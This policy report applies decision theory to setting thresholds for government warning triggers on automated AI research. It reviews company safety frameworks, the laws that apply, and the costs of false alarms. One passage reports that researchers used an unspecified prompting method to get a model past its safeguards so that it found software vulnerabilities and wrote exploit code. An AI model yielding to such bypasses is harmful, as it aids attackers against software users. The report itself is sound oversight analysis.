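# Setting the sensitivity of government warning triggers for automated AI research

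## What a trigger is and the two ways it can fail

A warning trigger for automated AI research is a rule, fixed in advance, that ties a measured sign of faster AI development to a response. Governments already use such rules for river floods, ordering an evacuation when the water passes a marked height. If the mark is too low, people leave their homes for nothing, and if it is too high, the order may come after the roads have flooded. A trigger for AI research involves the same choice, but nobody has yet seen automated AI research cause a disaster, and some researchers think the damage could be permanent.

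### How AI research could feed on itself

AI research automation means AI systems doing AI research and development (R&D) work that people used to do. Some of that work is scientific, such as forming hypotheses, designing experiments and deciding which ideas get computing time. The rest is engineering, such as writing code for experiments, fixing bugs and building the simulated environments in which models train. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expert workshop held in July 2025 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. According to the report, the leading companies were already using their own best models for such work, often before releasing them, and coding seemed to benefit the most. One company employee at the workshop described using internal tools to generate around a thousand training environments, far more than one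 person could have made.

According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that by August, AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI R&D work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

The worry is a feedback loop in which a better model does more research, the extra research brings the next model sooner, and that model does even more. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI, as GovAI points out, while parallel copies of an AI system could add the equivalent of millions more. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that a machine cleverer than people would set off an "intelligence explosion", a term still used today.

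The loop may not keep speeding up. Research gets harder as the easy ideas are used up, and some tasks may stay hard to automate for a long time. The loop speeds up only if research output grows by more than the work needed for the next advance. Suppose a new model doubles the research a company does in a month. If the next advance takes one and a half times as much work as the last, it arrives in three quarters of the time, and the loop speeds up. If it takes three times as much work, it arrives in one and a half times the time, and the loop slows down.

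Experts disagree about which case is nearer the truth. Toner and colleagues write that most workshop participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to very high degrees of automation or a slower climb that levels off much earlier. More data may not settle the disagreement, because each camp interprets the data using its own assumptions about how AI research works. This makes designing a trigger harder, since the two camps could draw opposite conclusions from the same measurement.

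The participants largely agreed that an explosion is possible and worth preparing for. Automation could leave people with less understanding of the research and less control over it, and faster progress would give them less time to notice a problem and step in. The acceleration might also happen inside a company, with few outward signs until its results appear all at once. The main argument for measuring the research itself is that a government that waits for visible effects could respond too late.

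### Indicator, threshold and response

A trigger consists of an indicator, a threshold and a response. The indicator is a measured quantity meant to show how much AI is speeding up AI research. The threshold is the value of the indicator, or the probability of danger, at which a response is due. The response is what someone has committed to do at that point.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, contains the most detailed example. In the version effective from July 2026, the company will consider its threshold for automated R&D met if its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The indicator of acceleration is the current rate of AI capability progress divided by a stated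 earlier baseline rate, which can be called the acceleration factor. The threshold for this factor is two.

The wording around that number does a lot of work. The doubled rate has to beat two baselines, the rate that Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three model generations, without significant help from AI. It also has to be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power, and that the trend would lead to still greater acceleration. And the company may either "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast can meet the threshold as well as a measurement. (Anthropic declared the threshold met in November 2026 on just such an expectation, in a securities filing that Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes.)

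Anthropic defines "double" as two years of baseline progress in one year. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each used to grow threefold a year, the baseline is a ninefold annual gain, and doubling it means an 81-fold gain in one year, not 18-fold. Doubling every researcher's output would not necessarily achieve this, because progress may not rise in proportion to research input.

Anthropic plans to respond by doing ambitious security research, keeping comprehensive logs of its internal AI development and having AI systems check them for threats, systematically testing how its models behave, strengthening its internal attempts to break its own safeguards, and publishing risk reports with outside review. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but states that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

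A trigger needs a response as well as an indicator and a threshold. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) propose testing whether AI agents do most of a laboratory's research and engineering by asking whether the laboratory would lose more productivity by giving up the agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. They attach safety recommendations to that threshold. But they call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and nobody has to do anything when a company crosses one.

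### False alarms and missed warnings

AI progress can be simplified into two states. In the steady state, it continues at close to its old rate. In the fast state, it is accelerating in a self-reinforcing way that calls for a response. The official in charge of the trigger cannot observe the state directly and sees only the indicator's reading.

| | Steady state | Fast state |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger fires** | False alarm | Correct warning, if there is still time to act |
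| **Trigger stays silent** | Correct silence | Missed warning (firing too late to help counts here as well) |

Because real indicators are noisy, a threshold placed between the two conditions can still produce both errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true acceleration factor is 1 in the steady state and 2 in the fast state, and that measurements follow a bell curve around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.5. A reading of 1.5 is then equally likely in either state. A single choice of threshold determines both error rates.

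| Threshold (illustrative) | False alarms, as a share of readings in the steady state | Missed warnings, as a share of readings in the fast state |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 31% | 7% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 16% |
| 1.75 | 7% | 31% |
| 2.0 | 2% | 50% |

Each step down the table reduces false alarms but increases missed warnings. The threshold of 2 in the last row misses half of all doublings, even though it seems the natural choice when the danger is a doubling. This is because half of the readings fall below the true value. Reducing both errors requires building a better indicator. If the scatter were halved to 0.25, a threshold of 1.5 would give about 2% of each error.

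### The thresholds that companies have set

Other companies have thresholds like Anthropic's. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's policy in July 2026 with OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025.

OpenAI's framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" when AI research is fully automated, as indicated by either an AI research scientist better than any human or a pace of improvement, sustained for several months, at which a full model generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. At Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

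Google DeepMind's framework likewise has separate levels for accelerating AI development and for automating it. The first applies when developers have used a model to accelerate AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. The second applies when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

All three companies watch the rate of progress, but their thresholds differ. Anthropic's is a twofold acceleration and OpenAI's Critical level is about fivefold, each measured against the company's own baseline. A threefold acceleration could therefore require one company to act but not another. Anterola and colleagues think this creates pressure toward the weakest standard, particularly since companies often rely on internal tests that outsiders cannot check. They propose a common minimum built in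 three steps: quantify AI progress, establish its baseline trend, then determine whether a new model breaks the trend. For cyberattacks, they start from expected harm. They don't do this for automated research because it could worsen many different dangers and has no single path to harm that they could model.

### What governments require

The law requires much less than this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. According to Anterola and colleagues, the two laws require companies to address catastrophic risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars in damage. SB 53 comes closest to addressing automated research when it requires large developers to send California's emergency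 services office regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Automated research counts as internal use, but the developer chooses what to measure.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and its preamble mentions models that train other models. Company frameworks served as a foundation for all three laws, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. That helps explain why the laws rely so heavily on documents the companies write themselves.

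The numerical thresholds in these laws measure the size of a training run. The EU presumes systemic risk when a developer trains a model with more than 10^25 computing operations, and SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26. An acceleration that came from better algorithms could leave the number of operations unchanged or even lower it.

The newest US federal instrument is an accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms more critically: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's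 *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have a numerical trigger for AI research automation. The evidence is partly indirect. In January, Toner and colleagues observed that existing transparency laws did not focus on indicators of research automation. In late September, GovAI was still urging policymakers to require companies to report such indicators, including the extent of automation and the pace of progress. Without required reporting, a government would struggle to set a threshold for these indicators.

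### The proposal for a waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), contains the most concrete proposal for a legal limit. It outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI improving AI, and a broader pacing of the frontier. The speed limit is a waiting period before a developer could use a significantly more capable new model to help build the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period for itself, which Amodei says it may lengthen over time.

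This trigger is unusual because its indicator is the arrival of a stronger model, so nobody has to estimate an acceleration factor. That removes one source of noise, though somebody must still judge what counts as "significantly more capable". The drawback is that developers must wait every time, whether progress is steady or fast. The wait also limits how often the loop can repeat. If each new model must wait 90 days before it works on its successor, the maximum is four times a year. A 60-day wait allows six, and a 14-day wait allows 26, a limit that would hardly matter unless progress became extraordinarily fast.

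In *AI*, Parekh (2026) summarizes the essay and notes that safety and security work could continue during Anthropic's own 14 days. Amodei presents the company's steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. The fifth element of the proposed law would be a trigger in the full sense, with capability thresholds that block the training or deployment of a model whose safety and security have not kept up. The politics look difficult, as Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

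### What a calibration needs

Anyone who wants to set a threshold on better grounds than a round number has to begin with the response, since both costs depend on it. A mistaken request for extra data costs little, while a mistaken halt to training costs a great deal. The inputs are:

- the response itself, and who carries it out;
- the cost of a false alarm and the cost of a missed warning;
- a prior probability, meaning how likely the fast state was before anyone looked at the indicator (without it, the error rates cannot tell an official how many alarms will be false);
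- the indicator's two error rates at each possible threshold;
- the timing, above all the detection delay, which runs from the start of an acceleration to the firing of the trigger, set against the time that the response needs to work;
- a risk tolerance, the chance of a stated harm that the decision-maker declares acceptable.

The costs and the probability combine in a short rule that compares expected losses.

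## From the costs of error to a threshold

### The break-even probability

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that AI progress is in the fast state, and must decide whether to order a response. Let F be the loss from a false alarm and M the loss from a missed warning. A response has a 90% chance of being a false alarm, so its expected loss, meaning the average over many such decisions, is 0.9F. The expected loss from not responding is 0.1M, so responding is better if M is more than nine times F.

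For any probability p of the fast state, responding has an expected loss of (1 − p)F and silence has an expected loss of pM. Responding is better when pM is larger than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

The fraction on the right is the break-even probability. Dividing its top and bottom by F gives 1 / (1 + M/F), so it depends only on the loss ratio, M/F. If the two errors cause equal losses, the official should respond when the probability of danger is above 50%. If a missed warning causes 20 times the loss of a false alarm, the break-even probability is 1 in 21, or 4.8%, and at a ratio of 100 it is about 1%. A government can therefore be right to respond even when it believes there is probably no danger.

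Each cost is the difference between the outcome of the mistake and the outcome of the right action in the same state. F is the cost of responding in the steady state minus the cost of doing nothing there. M is the harm from silence in the fast state minus the harm and expense that would have remained after a timely response. Skipping the subtraction can badly distort the ratio of M to F. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) gives figures for lead-poisoning tests. A missed case costs $6,159 and a correctly diagnosed case costs $4,361, so M is $1,798. A false positive costs $168 and a correctly cleared patient costs $63, so F is $105. The loss ratio is about 17, whereas dividing the costs without subtracting would give about 37.

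It is easy to count the benefit of a correct alarm twice. *When should the fire alarm go off*, a post on the forum LessWrong, derives the rule for setting off a sprinkler system. Its first version counted a fire that burned as a loss and also counted a fire put out in time as a gain. A commenter pointed out that the sprinklers are worth only the damage they prevent minus the cost of setting them off.

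The rule assumes that the government wants the lowest average loss. A government that puts extra weight on avoiding the worst outcomes would need a different rule.

### Weather forecasts and radar screens

Meteorologists call this rule the cost-loss model. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson describes a user who can either pay a cost C for protection, whatever the weather, or risk a larger loss L. Protection is cheaper on average when the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L, which is the same break-even probability. A false alarm wastes C, while a missed warning costs L − C, because a user who had been warned would still have paid C for protection.

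Richardson traces the model back to Ångström in 1922. Glahn (2004) counts Jack Thompson's 1952 paper and his 1955 paper with Glenn Brier among the landmarks of the field. Allan Murphy later studied what forecasts are worth to users with different costs, and in 1977 put C/L for orchard owners at between 0.02 and 0.05, which is a loss ratio of 19 to 49. Richardson also lists 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting winter roads, which are loss ratios of 32 and 7. A loss ratio of 20 is therefore not unusual for decisions about weather.

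The model also shows why one alarm cannot suit every user. Richardson studied a yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead. Users whose C/L was near 0.3 got up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, but users below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. When users instead received a probability and each acted at their own break-even point, everyone did better. Similarly, a department with a cheap response should act at a lower probability than one with an expensive response, so a government office that estimates the chance of the fast state should publish the estimate as well as the alarm.

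Radar engineers approached the problem through measurement. An operator who sees a blip that could be an aircraft or noise needs to know how strong it must be before raising the alarm. Swets, Dawes and Monahan, in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (2000), credit Peterson, Birdsall and Fox with deriving the best cut-off in 1954. The method, called signal detection theory, then spread into psychology, where Green and Swets wrote the standard textbook in 1966. Scurich (2022) proposes it for aviation security, where the errors are letting a dangerous passenger through and stopping a harmless one. In medicine, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives similar thresholds for deciding whether to treat a patient, test further or do nothing.

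### From a probability to a reading

The break-even rule requires a probability, but an indicator produces a reading, such as an acceleration factor of 1.6. The likelihood ratio links the two by measuring how many times as likely that reading is in the fast state as in the steady state. The reading is evidence for the fast state if the ratio is above 1 and against it if the ratio is below 1.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, is simplest in odds. A prior probability of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after the reading. If the reading is four times as likely in the fast state as otherwise, the ratio is 4, so the odds become even and the probability rises to 50%. That is just enough to justify a response if a false alarm and a missed warning have equal costs.

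In general, the official should respond when:

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M)

Here p is the prior probability of the fast state, so the first factor is the prior odds against it. The second factor is the reciprocal of the loss ratio. The evidence needed therefore rises as the fast state becomes less likely and falls as the loss from missing it grows.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows, for every threshold, the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the share of fast states that the trigger catches on the vertical axis. According to *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025), the plot emerged from radar research after the Second World War. At a very strict threshold, the trigger never fires, which puts it at the bottom left corner. Loosening the threshold moves the point up and to the right, until the trigger always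 fires and catches every fast state. A worthless indicator gives a diagonal line, because its alarms are equally common in both states. The better the indicator, the more the curve bulges towards the top left corner.

The slope at any point on the curve equals the likelihood ratio of a reading exactly at the corresponding threshold, so the best point is where the slope equals the right-hand side of the rule above. Loosening the threshold moves right along the curve, and it is worthwhile only up to that point. Beyond it, the extra false alarms do more harm than catching the extra fast states prevents.

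### The running example

The rest of this report uses a single illustrative example with invented numbers. The prior probability of the fast state is 0.2. The indicator is a measured acceleration factor, whose readings follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.0 in the steady state and 2.0 in the fast state. The standard deviation is 0.4 in both, so this indicator is slightly more precise than the one in the earlier table of error rates. Given one reading from each state, the fast-state reading would be higher 96% of the time.

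For two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio of a reading x is e raised to the power (x − 1.5) / 0.16. Here 1.5 is the midpoint between the means, and 0.16 is the squared standard deviation divided by the distance of 1 between the means. A reading of 2.0 is about 23 times more likely in the fast state, so it raises the probability of that state from 20% to 85%.

Setting this likelihood ratio equal to the required one, and solving for x, gives the threshold:

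threshold = 1.5 + 0.16 ln(4F/M)

The 4 is the prior odds against the fast state, and "ln" is the natural logarithm.

| Loss ratio M/F (illustrative, prior 0.2) | Break-even probability | Likelihood ratio needed | Threshold | False alarms in the steady state | Missed warnings in the fast state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 1.72 | 3.6% | 24.3% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 0.2 | 1.24 | 27.2% | 2.9% |
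| 100 | 1.0% | 0.04 | 0.98 | 51.5% | 0.6% |

At a loss ratio of 100, the threshold falls below the average reading for steady progress, and the trigger fires more than half the time when nothing is wrong. This happens because the government started out believing there was a 20% chance of the fast state, and at this ratio any chance above 1% justifies a response. It should therefore have been responding before it saw the indicator. The same is true at a ratio of 20, where the break-even probability is 4.8%. In both rows, a reading can change the decision only by giving the government grounds to stand down. At a ratio of 100, the reading must be at least 25 times more likely in the steady state than in the fast state to do so.

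Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models, where a higher loss ratio requires more testing. A regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds, needs test results that shift those odds a hundredfold towards safety. That takes 915 prompts without a failure if the unsafe model would misbehave on 1% of prompts and the safe one on 0.5%. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it takes 92,097.

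### When the fast state is unlikely

If the prior is 0.02 instead of 0.2, the odds against the fast state rise from 4 to 49, so 49 replaces 4 in the formula.

| Loss ratio M/F (illustrative, prior 0.02) | Threshold | False alarms in the steady state | Missed warnings in the fast state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 0.3% | 62.0% |
| 20 | 1.64 | 5.4% | 18.6% |
| 100 | 1.39 | 16.7% | 6.2% |

Every threshold rises by 0.40, one standard deviation of the indicator. At a loss ratio of 20, the trigger now misses almost a fifth of fast states, compared with 3% before. Its false-alarm rate is much lower, but a larger share of its alarms are false (76%, up from 53%) because fast states are so rare.

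Tuberculosis testing shows how strong this effect can be. Kaivanto and Steel apply the same cost estimate, in which missing a case is 400 times as bad as a false positive, to the same test in three places. In the United States, where they put prevalence at 0.05%, the best cut-off gives a false-positive rate of 1.6% and catches 14% of cases. In Lusaka province in Zambia, where prevalence was 0.87%, it gives a false-positive rate of 78% and catches 96% of cases.

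The first row of the table shows why it can be misleading to judge a trigger by how often it is right. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, from an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts that the American meteorologist John Finley issued in 1884. He was right 96.6% of the time, but a critic noted that he would have been right 98.2% of the time by never forecasting a tornado. Counting correct forecasts, however, treats a missed tornado and a false alarm as equally bad. Finley caught 28 of the 51 tornadoes and raised 72 false alarms, so his forecasts were better than never forecasting a tornado if a miss is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm, and most people living in a tornado's path would say it is.

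### The objection that the costs are invented

An obvious objection is that nobody knows F or M, because no government has ever halted AI research by mistake and nobody has seen the fast state. If the costs are made up, so is the threshold calculated from them, and stating it to two decimal places makes it look like a measurement.

Kaivanto (2025), who favors the method, uses signal detection theory in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* to argue that modest versions of those two principles are compatible, since each asks regulators to count the costs of one kind of mistake. Yet he concludes that nobody can credibly identify the costs of error for general-purpose AI models, which people can use for almost anything.

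The objection is right about the individual costs, but the rule needs only their ratio, which people can often judge even when they can't estimate either cost. Swets and colleagues advise decision-makers who can't or won't estimate each cost and benefit to "settle for taking their ratio." The tuberculosis figure of 400, for example, came from asking physicians about the relative value of right and wrong diagnoses.

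The ratio can also be rough. It enters the threshold through a logarithm, so doubling it in the running example, say from 20 to 40, lowers the threshold by only 0.11 (from 1.24 to 1.13), about a quarter of the indicator's standard deviation. A tenfold disagreement between advisers moves the threshold by 0.37, so an analyst should show the results for the whole range of ratios. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donated kidneys, fixes seven cost ratios in advance, from 0.1 to 9, and evaluates its decisions at each. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), on sorting computer-security alerts, sets a missed attack at ten times the cost of a false alarm and escalates any alert with a probability above 9.1%, a cutoff that readers who prefer another ratio can recalculate.

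### Reading the loss ratio back from a threshold

Every threshold implies a loss ratio, even if the people setting it refuse to choose one. If a doctor orders more tests whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 5%, they are acting as if a missed cancer were 19 times as bad as a needless test. Lowering the threshold to 2% raises the implied ratio to 49.

The implied ratio is sometimes hard to defend. *The boy who cried wolf*, by Roulston and Smith, discusses how the United Kingdom's national weather service issued early warnings of severe weather when the probability reached 60%. By the break-even rule, that threshold makes a missed storm only two thirds as costly as a false alarm, which seems far too low for severe weather. Roulston and Smith suggest that a high threshold may still be worth its misses if false alarms make people less willing to follow later warnings, a cost that the break-even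 rule leaves out. A simple version of their model, which includes this cost, puts the best threshold at 58%.

Rules that seem to avoid value judgments also imply a loss ratio. A popular rule for setting medical cut-offs is to maximize Youden's index, which is the share of sick people the test catches plus the share of healthy people it clears, minus one. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, points out that this commits the user to a loss ratio that depends on how common the disease is. In the running example, the index is highest at a threshold of 1.5, which implies a loss ratio of 4 if the prior is 0.2 and 49 if the prior is 0.02.

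Turning the threshold formula around gives the implied loss ratio for any threshold x:

implied M/F = ((1 − p) / p) × e^((1.5 − x) / 0.16)

| Threshold (illustrative) | Implied loss ratio, prior 0.2 | Implied loss ratio, prior 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 19 | 234 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 49 |
| 1.75 | 0.84 | 10 |
| 2.0 | 0.18 | 2.2 |

The last row uses the round number that appears in Anthropic's policy. With a prior of 0.2, a government that waits for a reading of 2.0 is acting as if a false alarm were nearly six times as costly as missing a self-reinforcing acceleration. If the true loss ratio is 20, this trigger has an expected loss of 2.0F per decision. The best threshold has an expected loss of 0.33F. Responding every time, without any indicator, has an expected loss of 0.8F, so the trigger at 2.0 is worse than having no indicator at all. (None of this is a verdict on Anthropic's actual rule,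 which also lets the company act on a forecast.)

Someone could still defend the threshold of 2.0 by arguing that the fast state is much less likely than 20%, or that the response is so damaging that a false alarm is the worse error. But with this indicator and a loss ratio of 20, keeping the threshold at 2.0 would require a prior of about 1 in 450 for the fast state. Other people can check or dispute either argument more easily than a threshold given without reasons.

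Current AI thresholds include little of this information. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that developers mostly define thresholds by what a model can do, as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm. Outsiders therefore have to supply their own prior and error rates before they can compute anything. Kaur's proposed template for reporting safety tests would help, since it includes the loss ratio and the prior odds alongside the threshold they produce.

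An implied ratio is not evidence of anyone's motives. Kaivanto and Steel make this point about a convention in many sciences, which is to accept a result if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Researchers may follow the convention out of habit, but the calculation shows which values would justify it, and people can then ask whether anybody holds them.

### Where the reply fails

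Some people reject the idea of a ratio. Kaivanto discusses "protected values", which their holders refuse to trade for any amount of anything else. If human survival is such a value, M is infinite, the break-even probability is zero, and the government must respond whatever the indicator shows. For someone who treats the freedom to innovate in the same way, F is infinite and the government should never respond. No measurement could settle this disagreement. Kaivanto answers that decision theory requires finite costs, which is true but won't persuade anyone who rejects that requirement.

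Very large finite ratios cause nearly the same problem. In the running example, at a loss ratio of about 30,000, the trigger fires on 99% of readings in the steady state. At that ratio the threshold is close to zero, and its exact position depends on the far tail of a bell curve that nobody has checked against data. The calculation still supports a response, but it can no longer calibrate an indicator. Anyone who assigns M an enormous value should argue directly for a permanent precaution and defend its cost.

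Disputed priors are a bigger problem in practice. The threshold depends only on the combination of the prior odds and the loss ratio, so someone who thinks the fast state is unlikely and someone who thinks a miss would do little harm can arrive at the same threshold. We can infer a loss ratio from a threshold only if people agree on the prior, and for automated AI research they don't. Officials can estimate a prior for tuberculosis by counting cases, but they have no past intelligence explosions from which to estimate one for automated AI research.

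At a loss ratio of 20, an official with a prior of 0.2 acts at 1.24 and an official with a prior of 0.02 acts at 1.64, so they disagree only about readings between those two values. Using the 0.02 threshold when the true prior is 0.2 adds 0.45F to the expected loss, while the opposite mistake adds 0.15F. *When should the fire alarm go off* finds the same asymmetry across a wide range of values when it misjudges the odds by a factor of 20, and the asymmetry is largest for dangers that are rare and very harmful. This is a reason to lean towards the higher prior when the loss ratio is large, but it doesn't determine how far to lean.

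More readings would settle the matter if both officials trusted the indicator, but they may not. Toner and colleagues described a workshop that found camps interpreting the same data through different assumptions, so the camps disagree about the likelihood ratios as well as the priors. Kaivanto analyses the extreme case, in which the public gives a measurement no credence. Every reading then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so each group sticks with the action that its own costs and priors already favoured, and the groups polarize.

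Using only two states is a simplification, because AI progress might also speed up for a while and then level off, as some of the workshop's participants expected. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this plateau state has a prior of 0.2 and an average reading of 1.5, which leaves priors of 0.6 for the steady state and 0.2 for the fast state. After a reading of 2.0, the probability of the fast state is then 63%, down from 85% with two states, because a temporary speed-up can also produce that reading.

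An official can still compare expected losses by adding them up over all three states. But a response during a plateau might be wasted, or it might gain useful time at a modest loss, and its value need not match its value in either of the other states. The official therefore needs a loss for each action in each state, and a threshold no longer implies a single loss ratio.

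## What a false alarm costs

Nearly all the loss from a false alarm comes from the response to it, so officials need a separate estimate of that loss, F, for each response they might attach to a trigger.

The cost of a false alarm, F, includes administrative work, companies' lost revenue, delayed benefits to users, and any lead the companies lose to rivals outside the government's reach. Adding up lost sales would overstate F, because when a customer switches to a competitor's product, the competitor gains a sale and the customer loses only the difference in value between the two products.

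### Data requests and audits

The cheapest responses to a false alarm cost mainly wages. Suppose a government asks five companies how much of their research is now done by AI systems. If each company assigns three people for a month, at $40,000 per person, and the agency spends $200,000 reading the answers, the total is about $800,000.

An outside audit takes more people for longer. If 20 auditors spend three months inside each company at the same rate, the five audits cost $12 million. For comparison, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, at least $84 million a year. The audits would use a seventh of that. Auditors could also leak the research methods they see, and the $12 million doesn't account for that risk.

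### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Restricting a release costs much more, and one real case gives a rough idea of how much. That case involved cyberattacks rather than automated research, but either danger could lead to the same response.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos went to a small group of cyber defenders with fewer safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Lawfare, this was the first time a government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

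The department's letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that Amazon researchers had used a prompting method to get past Fable's safeguards, so that it identified software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit one. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had taken concerns to the White House. Some reporting also mentioned a suspicion that Chinese companies were training their own models on Fable's outputs.

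Anthropic disputed the danger, saying that every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts demanded a reversal of the ban. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had "refused to fix" the problem, which he called "easily resolved", according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). Just Security noted that the government's reason for singling out Anthropic was unclear, and that some people suspected a link to the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

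On 26 June the department let a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. It had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for them, according to the letter that Tech Policy Press quotes. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable returned on 1 July.

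Anthropic's tests suggest this was a false alarm, because the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. But most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a lot to lose, and the government has not published its own. The bypass was also real, and the company fixed it only after the order. The government had set no threshold in advance, so outsiders can't check whether the finding crossed one. Even if the alarm was justified, the order may have been too broad. It kept the models from foreign employees and from allied countries' cyber defenders, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out.

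### What the withdrawal cost

*Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May and $65 billion in July, and that Fable later settled at about 11% of business spending on the company's tools. Assuming Fable would have had the same share in June, the 19 days without it cost Anthropic roughly $270 million to $370 million in sales. The true loss was probably smaller, because Anthropic's other models stayed on sale and many customers could use those instead.

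Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, estimated that users lost $12 million an hour, as Traders Union's *Garry Tan* reports. He assumed that 5 million developers cost $90 an hour each, that Fable did 17.8% of their work, and that it made this work about 15% more productive. Fable was unavailable for 12 working days, so at eight hours a day his figure comes to about $1.2 billion. That looks too high, because the 17.8% share came from 48 hours of use and developers who lost Fable could still use the next best model. If Fable did 10% of the work and made it 5% more productive than that model would, both guesses, the loss would be about $220 million.

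The order's effect on Anthropic did not last long. Hammond reports that revenue growth fell in June, largely because of the order, and then rebounded. After the order, FutureSearch, a forecasting company, kept its central estimate of Anthropic's revenue in May 2027 at $93 billion a year, but lowered the chance that Anthropic would sell shares to the public by then from 88% to 78%. It also cut the low end of its valuation range from $750 billion to $627 billion, then raised it to about $720 billion when the government lifted the order. Anthropic priced its share offering on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected.

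These figures are one forecaster's judgments, and they describe an order that ended quickly. A six-month restriction would have given customers time to rebuild their products around a competitor's model, and they might not have come back.

### A 90-day hold on research use

The most burdensome response here bars a company for 90 days from using a new model to build the next one, much like the waiting period Amodei proposed. The company can still sell the new model, so the burden comes from the delay to its successor.

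The delay is shorter than 90 days, because researchers keep working with the old model. If the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one does, the hold delays the next model by:

90 × (1 − 1/s) days

A new model that speeds up research by a quarter gives a delay of 18 days. One that doubles the speed gives 45 days. The second case sounds like the fast state, in which the alarm would be correct. A hold therefore tends to be cheapest when it is a mistake, because a model that adds little to the speed of research is little loss to the researchers. (The exception is a steady state in which research is getting harder and each new model only just makes up for it. A hold would then slow progress below its old rate.)

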